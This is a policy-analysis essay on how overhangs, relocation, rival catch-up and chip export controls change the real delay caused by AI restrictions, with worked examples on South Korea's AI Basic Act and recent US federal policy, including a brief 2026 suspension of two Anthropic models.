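Forecasts of how long a waiting period or a compute cap delays AI mostly leave out how people respond to the restriction. Developers can make up for lost time once a restriction ends, or move their work to a country without it. Rival governments may pull ahead, or learn to make what they can no longer buy. These responses can shrink, cancel or even reverse a policy's initial effect on AI development.

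### Catching up after a pause

Suppose a government halts frontier development for a year but lets developers keep installing chips. When the halt ends, developers have far more compute than when it began, so they advance faster than they would have a year earlier. An overhang is compute, or any other input, that builds up during a slowdown and allows faster progress afterwards.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates how much of the delay disappears in one scenario. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the scenario lasts 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every year under the square-root assumption.

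If developers pause for the first 12 months, a milestone that would have arrived after $t_0$ months arrives after $t_p$ months instead, where

$$2^{t_p/12} = 2^{t_0/12} + 1$$

The 1 represents the research developers missed during the pause. It is the same for every milestone, while the term next to it grows, so the pause matters less for later milestones.

| Arrival without the pause | Arrival with the pause | Delay |
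|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 12 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 15.3 months | 9.3 months |
| 12 months | 19.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 18 months | 23.2 months | 5.2 months |

Better models speed up research in this scenario too, but that does not affect the delays, because the developer's best model at any given milestone is the same with or without the pause.

The earlier example of a six-month halt assumed no catching up, so it delayed every capability by six months. Under Gan's assumptions, a six-month halt at the start would delay the last milestone by only 2.4 months. A year-long pause starting in month 10 would delay that milestone by about eight and a half months, because developers would lose more research and have less time to make it up.

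The delay in this formula never falls below zero, however long developers have to catch up. A pause could speed up development only if it left developers with more compute or better methods than they would have had without it, for example because they bought extra chips to prepare for the restart.

A government that wants the full delay to last can limit research after the pause. Gan calculates that a developer that starts a year late reaches every milestone exactly a year late if it puts one eighth of its compute into capability research instead of half.

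### When catch-up is weak

People often object that slowing AI down would create an overhang that only makes progress faster later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* accepts this for a limit on training compute only if progress can return roughly to where it would have been, and either the limit ends suddenly or companies find a way round it.

Whether the first condition holds depends on how the policy ends. A limit might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government alarmed by a rival's breakthrough might drop it. If the limit stays in force and companies can't evade it, they never get to use the overhang. If the government raises the limit gradually, companies use the overhang slowly.

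The second condition probably holds only in part, because developers learn from each training run. A run of $10^{28}$ operations would go better for a team that had completed one of $10^{27}$ a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, investors, talented staff and user data, so a developer that has stopped improving its models gets less of each. AI Impacts concludes that catch-up would be partial but does not claim to know how much would occur.

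Gan's scenario leaves out these losses because it assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules are. Suppose instead that investors became cautious and compute only doubled during the paused year, rather than quadrupling, before returning to its old growth rate. The last milestone would then be 8.4 months late instead of 5.2. If compute stopped growing for the whole year, every milestone would be 12 months late. The delay depends heavily on whether companies keep buying chips they can't use for research, which they probably will while customers are waiting for capacity.

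Some policies create little overhang. A tax that raises the price of compute leaves developers with fewer chips, and a rule that slows the spread of research ideas doesn't build up a stock of unused ideas.

An analyst can start checking for catch-up during the pause. If chip orders and data-centre construction continue as before, an overhang is building. If they fall sharply, much of the delay will probably last. The timing of milestones after the restart is better evidence. In Gan's scenario, a milestone that was 12 months away when the year's pause began arrives seven months after development resumes. If it instead takes the full 12 months, developers have not caught up, and the original estimate of a year's delay was right.

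### Moving to another country

A developer can avoid a country's rule about training models by training them elsewhere. Moving is much less useful if the rule also covers developers that only sell in that country, as New York's RAISE Act does at the state level.

Researchers can move within months. An existing data centre stays where it is, but a company can build the next one abroad, or keep its researchers at home and rent computing capacity in another country. A law may then appear to have stopped domestic training when it has only changed where the chips are.

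Suppose a strict law leads 200 of the leading country's 1,000 frontier researchers to move to a second country that has 500. If each country's compute stays the same, research slows by about 12% in the first country and speeds up by about 20% in the second, according to the formula Tadepalli uses. The world's best model improves about 12% more slowly while the first country stays ahead. If the second country overtakes it, the law may have sped up frontier progress.

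A whole company could also move abroad, keeping its staff and its access to chips. The country would lose a frontier developer, perhaps permanently, but global AI development would be delayed only by the few months the move took.

The United States has an unusual advantage in limiting relocation because developers almost everywhere want chips that it controls. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes a US rule from January 2025 that would have required licences for exports of advanced AI chips worldwide, with exemptions for close allies. The rule would also have made the largest American cloud companies keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States. The Trump administration dropped it before it took effect, but a similar rule could make it hard for developers to escape American limits by moving abroad.

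Firms sometimes follow another country's rules because they depend on its technology, even if they don't move or sell there. When the US tightened its conditions for making advanced chips for Chinese designers, foreign chip factories such as Taiwan's TSMC immediately became reluctant to take the work. The Dutch and Japanese makers of chip machinery complied only in part. By early 2025 their governments had restricted spare parts and upgrades for China but still let the companies service machines already installed there. The companies argued that if they left, Chinese engineers they had trained would take over.

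That suggests foreign firms will follow a stricter AI rule if refusing would lose them access to chips or a large market, and resist it if their own government will protect them. Building one model that meets the strictest rules can also be cheaper than maintaining several versions. A rule about the finished product spreads more easily this way than a limit on research, because a foreign developer can meet a product rule without slowing its research.

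Staff moves would be the earliest sign of relocation, appearing perhaps within six months of a law. The locations of new data centres would take one to two years to become clear. Threats to leave are weak evidence, because a company that opposes a law has a reason to make them even if it has no plans to go. If a developer did move and its next models were as good and as frequent as before, the analyst should stop counting its departure as a global slowdown.

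### How long a leader can slow down alone

Even if nobody relocates, a rival may catch up with a country that slows down. But a rival that has been copying the leader will also slow down somewhat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower country that is six months behind and advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. If the leader halts completely, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer.

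The leader's halt therefore slows AI development worldwide for at least a year in this scenario. It continues to do so after that, because the follower's research runs at only about 13% of the pace that the leader could manage with equally capable models. A leader that slows down without stopping needs to put only 0.86% of its compute into capability research to stay ahead. If it puts in 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

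These results depend on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying. Nobody has measured that share. Gan derives a figure of 81% from the AI Futures Project's judgments that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In a simpler version of the calculation, an eight-month lead implies 58% and a four-month lead implies 94%. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months rather than 12.

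The rival's progress would show fairly quickly which assumption is closer to the truth. If the rival initially relied on copying for 81% of its progress, it should slow to about 60% of its initial speed once half the gap has closed, assuming its compute hasn't grown. If its models kept improving at the old rate, the leader's slowdown would soon no longer slow AI development worldwide.

The two countries could instead agree to pause together, and neither would be overtaken as long as both complied. But the overhang would keep growing as compute grew. A follower that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to reach the leader's level at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a violation would at first find it before the follower caught up, but a year into the pause they would find it too late. A joint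 pause can therefore become less stable even if neither country has broken it, so an analyst shouldn't assume that a five-year agreement will delay AI by five years.

### US chip controls and Chinese AI

The controls that the US has placed on chip exports to China since October 2022 are the best real-world test of how a rival responds. They restrict sales of advanced AI chips, the machinery for making them and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip's processor. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are really aimed at advanced AI, which needs enormous amounts of compute, rather than at the chip industry itself.

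Supporters say the controls slow Chinese AI development, and critics say they speed up China's chip industry. Both claims can be true, because the first is about AI models and the second is about chips. The two sides disagree only about whether Chinese developers will eventually have more compute than they would have had without the controls.

There is strong evidence that Chinese developers are short of compute. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined satellite images of a data center in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer. They estimated its power capacity from the size and number of its cooling units, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips it contained. They concluded that its computing power was equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to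 141,000).

Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, though two others probably match or slightly exceed it. It has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or about an eighth at the top of the confidence interval. Cottier and Bye expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so in computing power Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Memory supply is the main limit on Huawei's production. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

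Market events fit these estimates. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand in China, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, can't buy the compute it needs.

None of this measures the effect of the controls directly, because Huawei would presumably trail Nvidia to some extent without them. The gap between models is also far smaller than the gap in compute, where Huawei's output is 4% of Nvidia's. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year despite America's much larger supply of chips. The AI Futures Project more recently estimated that the US still leads by only four to eight months. Copying and the foreign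 chips that Chinese companies already have may explain much of why the gap between models is so small.

### Growth in China's chip industry

The critics point to how quickly Chinese companies are learning to do without American chips. Huawei's production in 2026 is nearly double the 800,000 chips it made in 2025. In early 2025, Rhodium Group reported that US policymakers already seemed to accept faster Chinese self-reliance as a drawback of the controls.

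Software has been one of Huawei's main weaknesses, and DeepSeek is helping to fix it. At the end of September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of its programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. On 1 December it published the code it uses to run models on them (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). DeepSeek says this system already handles large-scale user traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (Yicai, *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, 2026). Other companies can now use DeepSeek's improvements. Shan and Patel expect Huawei's technology to become DeepSeek's main platform by 2028 or even 2027.

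That is good evidence that Huawei's chips can run models for customers. Training a frontier model on them is harder, because so many chips have to work together. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are only beginning to power training runs. Serving customers on Huawei's chips can still help development, because it frees DeepSeek's Nvidia chips for research.

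Some other claims deserve more caution. In 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but Huawei still can't supply its home market. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), a state newspaper's report, describes a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips that could meet 5 to 10% of the country's demand for AI text if it did nothing else. Estimating the cluster's total compute also requires knowing how fast each chip is.

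Huawei's growth has also depended on foreign parts. Epoch AI expects about a third of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to use stockpiled or smuggled memory, and the stockpile should run out by the end of the year. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concludes that the controls limit Huawei's most important ways of expanding and that Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

### The baseline behind each argument

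Supporters of the controls assume that without them Chinese developers would buy American chips in huge numbers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, which makes this assumption plausible. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so those sales would provide more than three times as much computing power as Huawei's output this year.

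Critics assume that the same sales would have taken customers from Huawei, leaving it with less money and worse software. That is plausible too, but China might have built up its chip industry anyway. Shan and Patel mention pressure from both inside and outside China to use only domestic technology. Any growth this pressure would have produced without the controls belongs in the baseline.

An invented example shows how much the estimated effect of the controls depends on the baseline. Suppose Chinese companies make chips equivalent to 0.9 million H100s in 2026 with the controls and 0.4 million without them, and that this output doubles every year in both cases. Without the controls, China also imports chips equivalent to three million H100s in 2026. The table shows the new compute China gets each year, in millions of H100-equivalents.

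| Year | With controls | Without controls, imports constant | Without controls, imports double yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 2027 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| 2028 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 13.6 |
| 2029 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 27.2 |
| 2030 | 14.4 | 9.4 | 54.4 |

If China's chip imports would have stayed constant without the controls, the controls start to increase its yearly supply of compute in 2029, and by the end of 2030 they have slightly increased the total it has received since 2026. If imports would have doubled every year, China never catches up with where it would have been without the controls. The second assumption seems more realistic, since demand for AI chips is growing quickly everywhere and each new generation of Nvidia chips is faster. The critics' case also depends on Huawei's output continuing to double after its supply of foreign memory runs out.

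The controls therefore probably slow Chinese AI development now and will for several more years, even though they also help Chinese chipmakers. The size of the delay is unknown, because nobody has a good estimate of how many chips China would have bought without the controls, and because copying makes the best Chinese models less dependent on Chinese compute.

The world's best model, by contrast, could improve faster. If Nvidia made three million fewer H100-equivalents for China and three million more for its other customers, those customers would get 23 million instead of 20 million, or 15% more. Under the square-root assumption, that could speed up their research by at most about 7%, and probably by much less, because the new chips add to a large existing stock.

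### Evidence that would change the verdict on chip controls

Huawei's production in 2027 will be an early test of how long the controls delay Chinese AI. If its total compute output keeps growing quickly without the stockpile, China's own memory industry is developing faster than Epoch AI expects, and the delay will be shorter. If output stalls, the stockpile was hiding part of the controls' effect.

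By 2028 it should also be clear whether Chinese developers can train leading models mainly on Chinese chips. One such model would show that they can. Several in a row, no further behind the best American models than Chinese models are today, would be strong evidence that the controls were no longer slowing Chinese development much. A growing gap would suggest that the controls were still slowing it, provided that Chinese developers had not also lost access to American research and to American models they could copy.

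The longer-term claim is that the controls will leave China with more compute than it would have had without them. This can hardly be tested before 2030. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei's main hope of closing the gap without better chipmaking machinery is an AI chip with stacked layers of processing circuits, and its first is due that year.

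Large sales of H200s to China would test the baselines much sooner. If Chinese developers bought millions and Huawei's orders fell, that would show the controls had been keeping compute from China, as supporters say, and also protecting Huawei, as critics say. If the Chinese government told companies to keep buying from Huawei instead, lifting the controls would do little to speed up Chinese AI.

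## Reaching a verdict on policies that do both

Many AI laws combine several measures, such as export controls, subsidies and waiting periods, which are hard to judge even individually. A law's net effect depends on all its parts and how they affect one another.

Counting a policy's provisions ignores how large an effect each one has, just as counting laws does. A required three-month wait before each training run could easily outweigh nine small grants. Provisions may also affect development at different times. A testing rule can delay the next model, while a grant for a data centre adds no compute until the building is finished.

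Counting also misses interactions. Suppose a law subsidises chips and also caps the compute that developers may use for research. Once developers reach the cap, extra chips can't speed up their research, so the subsidy achieves less than it would alone. Other combinations strengthen each other. If a ministry buys only models that have passed a safety test, a test it trusts may lead it to buy more of them. In symbols,

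$$D_{\text{net}} = D_{\text{promotion}} + D_{\text{rules}} + I$$

where $D_{\text{promotion}}$ is the delay if only the promotion measures are in force (usually a negative number), $D_{\text{rules}}$ is the delay if only the rules are in force, and $I$ is the interaction, meaning whatever the whole law adds to or takes away from the sum of the other two.

### A worked example

Suppose a law gives developers cheap loans for data centres, which raises the rate of progress by 3%. The same law requires them to test each new generation of frontier models before using it for research, which sets their research back by 15 days each time. The testing rule covers only the next three generations.

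With the loans alone, a milestone that was $t$ months away arrives after $t/1.03$ months. That saves about 2.9% of the time, or 21 days for a milestone 24 months away. The testing rule adds 45 days over the three generations, so the law as a whole delays the milestone by 24 days.

For a milestone 60 months away, the testing rule still causes a delay of 45 days, because the rule ended long before then. The loans have had more time to take effect and bring the milestone forward by 53 days, so it arrives 8 days sooner overall. The two effects cancel out for a milestone about 51 months away.

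The baseline can matter more than either. Suppose that if this law had failed, the legislature would have passed a rule that added 180 days and offered no loans. Compared with that rule, the law brings the 24-month milestone forward by 156 days.

| Milestone and baseline | Loans save | Testing adds | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months away, no other law | 21 days | 45 days | 24 days later |
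| 60 months away, no other law | 53 days | 45 days | 8 days sooner |
| 24 months away, a 180-day rule otherwise | 21 days | 45 days instead of 180 | 156 days sooner |

These figures depend on four assumptions: the loans work from the first day, all three generations come out within 24 months, developers never make up the lost time, and the loans and the testing rule don't affect each other. The next table shows how changing one of these assumptions affects the first two results.

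| Change to the example | 24 months away | 60 months away |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 24 days later | 8 days sooner |
| The loans take a year to have any effect | 34 days later | 2 days later |
| Only two generations come out in the first 24 months | 9 days later | 8 days sooner |
| Developers make up half the lost time after the rule ends | 24 days later | 31 days sooner |
| The rule ends on a fixed date, and faster progress brings a fourth generation under it | 39 days later | 7 days later |
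| Customers trust tested models, and the extra sales raise the 3% to 5% | 10 days later | 42 days sooner |

The last two rows are interactions. In both, one part of the law changes how much the other part does.

The milestone 24 months away arrives late in every row, so an analyst could be fairly confident that the law delays it. The result for 60 months changes direction twice, which reporting only "8 days sooner" would hide. The 156-day gain is large enough that none of these changes would reverse it, but it was calculated as if the stricter rule was certain to pass. If the rule had less than about a 13% chance of passing, the law's expected effect is still a delay.

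The example also leaves out rivals. If the law covers only one country and another is close behind, the world's best model might be delayed by less than 24 days.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), it made South Korea the first country to combine its AI strategy, industrial promotion and regulation in a single statute. ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation, thinks this makes mistakes more damaging, because a flaw in one part weakens the others.

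Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, reports that Korean lawmakers describe 80 to 90% of the Act as promotion. The legal scholar Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, classifies only 16 of its 43 articles (37%) as promoting AI, with 12 regulating it, 10 dealing with institutions and 5 containing general provisions. Counting every article as promotion except the six that put duties directly on companies would give 86%, which is within the lawmakers' range. These percentages don't measure how much the Act speeds up or slows down AI development.

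According to Park, the Act has both kinds of provision because officials at the Ministry of Science and ICT, who mainly wanted a legal basis for promotion, accepted regulation to win over civic groups and progressive lawmakers. An earlier version would have let companies launch AI first and face regulation later. Civic groups and the national human rights commission objected, and the bill lapsed. A law with the same promotion but no duties may therefore never have been a realistic alternative.

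The Act commits the government to support AI research, data centres, technical standards and startups. ITIF puts the government's AI budget at 10.1 trillion won (about $6.7 billion) for 2026, up from 3.3 trillion won in 2025. But the government would probably have spent much of this without the Act. Lee treats the government's main technology funds as separate from it. Korea's AI Safety Institute opened a month before the National Assembly passed the Act, and the president expanded the committee that coordinates AI policy by decree in September 2025, four months before the Act took effect.

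The duties for large models in South Korea's AI law apply if a model took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, uses state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect people's fundamental rights, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. According to the law firm Cooley, the developer must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks, and may have to report the results to the ministry. It does not need approval first. The privacy lawyer Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, expects very few models ever to meet the criteria, so the duties probably cover few Korean models, if any.

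More companies have to consider the duties for high-impact AI, which cover sensitive uses such as medical devices, hiring, loans and decisions by public bodies. Providers must plan for risks, explain the system's results, let people intervene and keep records. Park found that the ministry's detailed rules put these duties on developers and distributors. Companies that use someone else's AI in their own business count as users whom the law protects.

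The penalties are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which would pay for about 67 hours of compliance work at $300 an hour. Cooley notes that the ministry can suspend a dangerous service, but the fine for disobeying its orders has the same limit. The ministry has also announced a grace period of at least a year, during which officials will generally not investigate or fine companies unless AI causes serious harm, such as a death.

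Some critics, including ITIF, think the Act does too much. ITIF wants lawmakers to drop the compute threshold, which it considers a poor guide to risk, and to replace paperwork with standards for how well a system performs. Min thinks the Act does too little and calls its regulation largely symbolic, pointing to low fines and a compute threshold ten times as high as the EU's. Both sides could be partly right, because a cautious startup may spend weeks preparing for duties that a less scrupulous company can ignore at little cost.

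Startups do seem worried. In a December 2025 survey of 101 AI startups by Startup Alliance, a Korean industry group, 98% were not ready for the Act. *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI* (Jie, 2026) reports that they had not yet taken formal steps to comply, and that some firms had delayed launches because they didn't know what the law required. Companies that have not begun to comply have not spent much on compliance, so the survey is better evidence of uncertainty than of cost. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported in November that it was still unclear who had which duties.

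#### Korean developers

For Korean developers, the relevant measure is the date when the best Korean model reaches a given capability. The baseline should include any AI funding that the government would have provided anyway.

As a rough calculation, suppose a hundred Korean developers each spent 2,810 hours on compliance, AEI's highest estimate for New York's RAISE bill. At $300 an hour, that would cost $84 million, or about 2% of the increase in the government's AI budget. If the Act was responsible for more than 2% of the increase, it added more money than compliance cost. But much of the budget goes to things other than development, and the calculation leaves out the cost of delayed launches.

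The Act will most likely have no detectable effect on Korea's best model by the end of 2027, though small startups may have lost some time in early 2026. Confidence in this verdict is low because nobody knows how much of the budget depended on the Act, and the duties may have more effect once the ministry starts issuing fines.

#### Adoption in Korea

The Act has a better chance of changing adoption. An amendment in force since 21 July 2026 requires public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). That should increase their use of AI, though they don't have to buy the products they consider.

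The amendment and the duties apply to some of the same purchases. CSET's English translation of the Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines high-impact AI to include systems that public bodies use to decide whether someone qualifies for a service. A company that sells such a system gets an advantage in procurement but must also meet the stricter rules. Those rules might make officials more willing to buy the system, or they might discourage small suppliers from offering one.

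Adoption has therefore probably grown a little faster in public bodies since July and a little slower where companies held back launches. The overall effect is unknown without figures on AI use before and after each change, preferably compared with figures from a similar country.

#### The global frontier

The Act's effect on the world's best model is probably close to zero. The leading developers are not Korean, and they can train and release models without Korean approval. Even if complying took one of them 2,810 hours, the earlier calculation for a developer with 1,000 researchers suggests that a capability a year away would arrive about seven hours late. The real delay is probably shorter, because much of the work overlaps with what California already requires.

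Korea could affect the frontier more through its chipmakers, since Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. But the Act's duties don't restrict memory production, and much of the state's support for chipmakers comes from other programmes.

All three verdicts may need revising soon, because the national AI strategy committee decided in November 2026 to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to 김 (2026), *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

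### US federal policy since 2025

Most frontier developers are in the United States, so federal policy there can affect the global frontier much more than Korean law. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 and has promised light regulation since. But in June 2026, his administration cut off access to two of the world's most capable models.

#### The AI Action Plan

The administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security. The plan recommends that agencies find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and that officials consider a state's AI regulations when they award AI funding. It also includes some safety measures, such as research into how models work and evaluations of their security risks.

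Much of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) promotes adoption. It says slow adoption, especially in large organisations, limits AI's benefits more than any shortage of models does. This is a reasonable argument for training hospital staff to use AI, but that training would not make the next frontier model arrive much sooner.

The measures most likely to speed up development are faster permits for chip factories and energy infrastructure, and a stronger electricity grid. If faster permits eventually gave developers 10% more research compute, a capability a year away would arrive about 17 days sooner under the square-root assumption. If chip supply were still the main limit on compute, the gain would be close to zero. Since a data centre takes one to two years to build, most of any gain would come after late 2026.

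#### The order against state AI laws

Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump then tried to weaken state laws by executive order.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It directed officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws and to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state ones. It did not itself repeal any state law. By June 2026 states were still passing AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury, though the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

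Even if the order blocked every existing state law on frontier models, a capability that is a year away would probably arrive only a few hours sooner, because complying with those laws takes so little of a large developer's time. The order would matter more if it prevented a much stricter law, such as one that required a licence for training.

State rules on data centres could also matter more. A local building ban that delays a large data centre by two years could slow development far more than a requirement to publish a transparency report. But the order tells officials not to propose overriding state laws on AI infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

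#### The removal of Anthropic's models

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. He had postponed an earlier signing because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order cannot be used to create a licensing requirement. The order could delay a release by a month without delaying development.

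Ten days later the government took a much more forceful step when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported this in Fortune the same night. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter imposing the restriction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

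The government did not publish its letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* said the company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the problem minor and said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new deployments.

The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Fable 5 was due to return the next day, after an absence of about 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

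More than a hundred technology executives had asked the government to lift the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes their letter, in which they argued that the ban had "risked America's AI leadership". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, speculated that some people who worry about AI's dangers might welcome the ban because it could slow development.

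The ban clearly interrupted adoption for Fable 5's customers, although Anthropic's older models remained available. It could also slow development directly, because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The formula for waiting periods gives a rough upper limit on the time lost. If the new models made research 20% faster than older ones, and all of Anthropic's researchers lost them for 19 days, the company lost

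$$19 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{1.2}\right) \approx 3.2 \text{ days}$$

of progress. If only 40% of its researchers were affected, the loss was a little over one day. With models that doubled the speed of research, the upper limit would be nine and a half days. Anthropic could also have recovered some of the loss by using the chips that normally served Fable 5 for research.

The direct effect on the world's best model was probably smaller, since other developers could continue their research. The indirect effects might last longer. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the ban would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go back to China, and make investors doubt that those companies were safe investments. If American developers permanently lost 1% of their researchers, a capability a year away would arrive about two days late, and one five years away about ten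 days late. But these are predictions about what people might do, and the ban ended before most of those researchers would have had time to move.

#### The net effect of federal policy

A suitable baseline for these measures together is the federal policy in force at the end of 2024. Compared with that, policy since then has probably brought frontier capabilities due in 2028 forward slightly. The gain could be anything from nothing to a few weeks, depending mostly on how much compute the faster permits add, because the other direct effects above amount to hours or days.

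Confidence in this verdict is low. If the new permits add little compute, the June ban could outweigh them. The ban also showed that a government that generally supports AI can still take a model off the market within hours. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the ban a remarkable contrast with the administration's earlier hands-off approach. An analyst who inferred the administration's effect on AI from its stated aims would have missed the ban.

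### What a complete verdict contains

A verdict on a policy should state the measure, place, date, baseline, size of the effect and degree of confidence. For the worked example, it would be: "Frontier capabilities that would arrive in two years with no new law will arrive about 24 days later worldwide under this one. We are 80% confident that the delay will be between 5 and 45 days." The range here is invented, but a reader needs one to check the forecast or bet against it.

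The table puts the real cases into the same form.

| Policy | Measure and place | Date | Baseline | Size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Capability of Korea's best model | End of 2027 | No Act, but any funding that would have come anyway | No detectable effect | Low |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Use of AI in Korea | End of 2026 | No Act | Slightly higher in public bodies, slightly lower where launches were late; overall direction unknown | Low |
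| Korea's AI Basic Act | Capability of the world's best model | End of 2027 | No Act | Less than a day late | High |
| US federal policy since January 2025 | Capability of the world's best model | 2028 | Policy at the end of 2024 | From no gain to a few weeks sooner | Low |
| The June 2026 ban, direct effect only | Capability of Anthropic's best model | End of 2026 | No ban | Probably one to three days late | Moderate |

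The verdict should separate confidence in the direction of an effect from confidence in its size, ideally by giving a probability for the direction and a range for the size.

It also helps to say what evidence would change the verdict. For US federal policy, this would be the number of data centres that opened earlier because of faster permits. For Korean developers, it would be budget documents showing that ministries received money because the Act required it.

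### When "mixed" is a useful answer

A verdict of "mixed" is informative when the analyst says what the policy speeds up and what it slows. The law in the worked example slows progress toward capabilities two years away and probably speeds it up toward those five years away. A legislator could use that result, perhaps by ending the testing rule sooner or starting the loans earlier. The verdict on AI use in Korea is less precise, but it still distinguishes public bodies from firms that delayed their launches.

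Once the analyst has fixed the measure, place, date and baseline, a law that contains both support and restrictions has a single net effect, which is to make the milestone arrive sooner, later or at about the same time. If the evidence can't show which, the verdict is "unknown" rather than "mixed". "Mixed" doesn't answer the question when it means only that the law contains both, since that is clear from reading it.

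People may also choose "mixed" because it offends nobody. A minister who calls the Korean Act "mixed for AI development" can agree with both ITIF and the civic groups. The minister could more usefully say whether the Act will make Korea's best model in 2027 better or worse, and how sure anyone can be.
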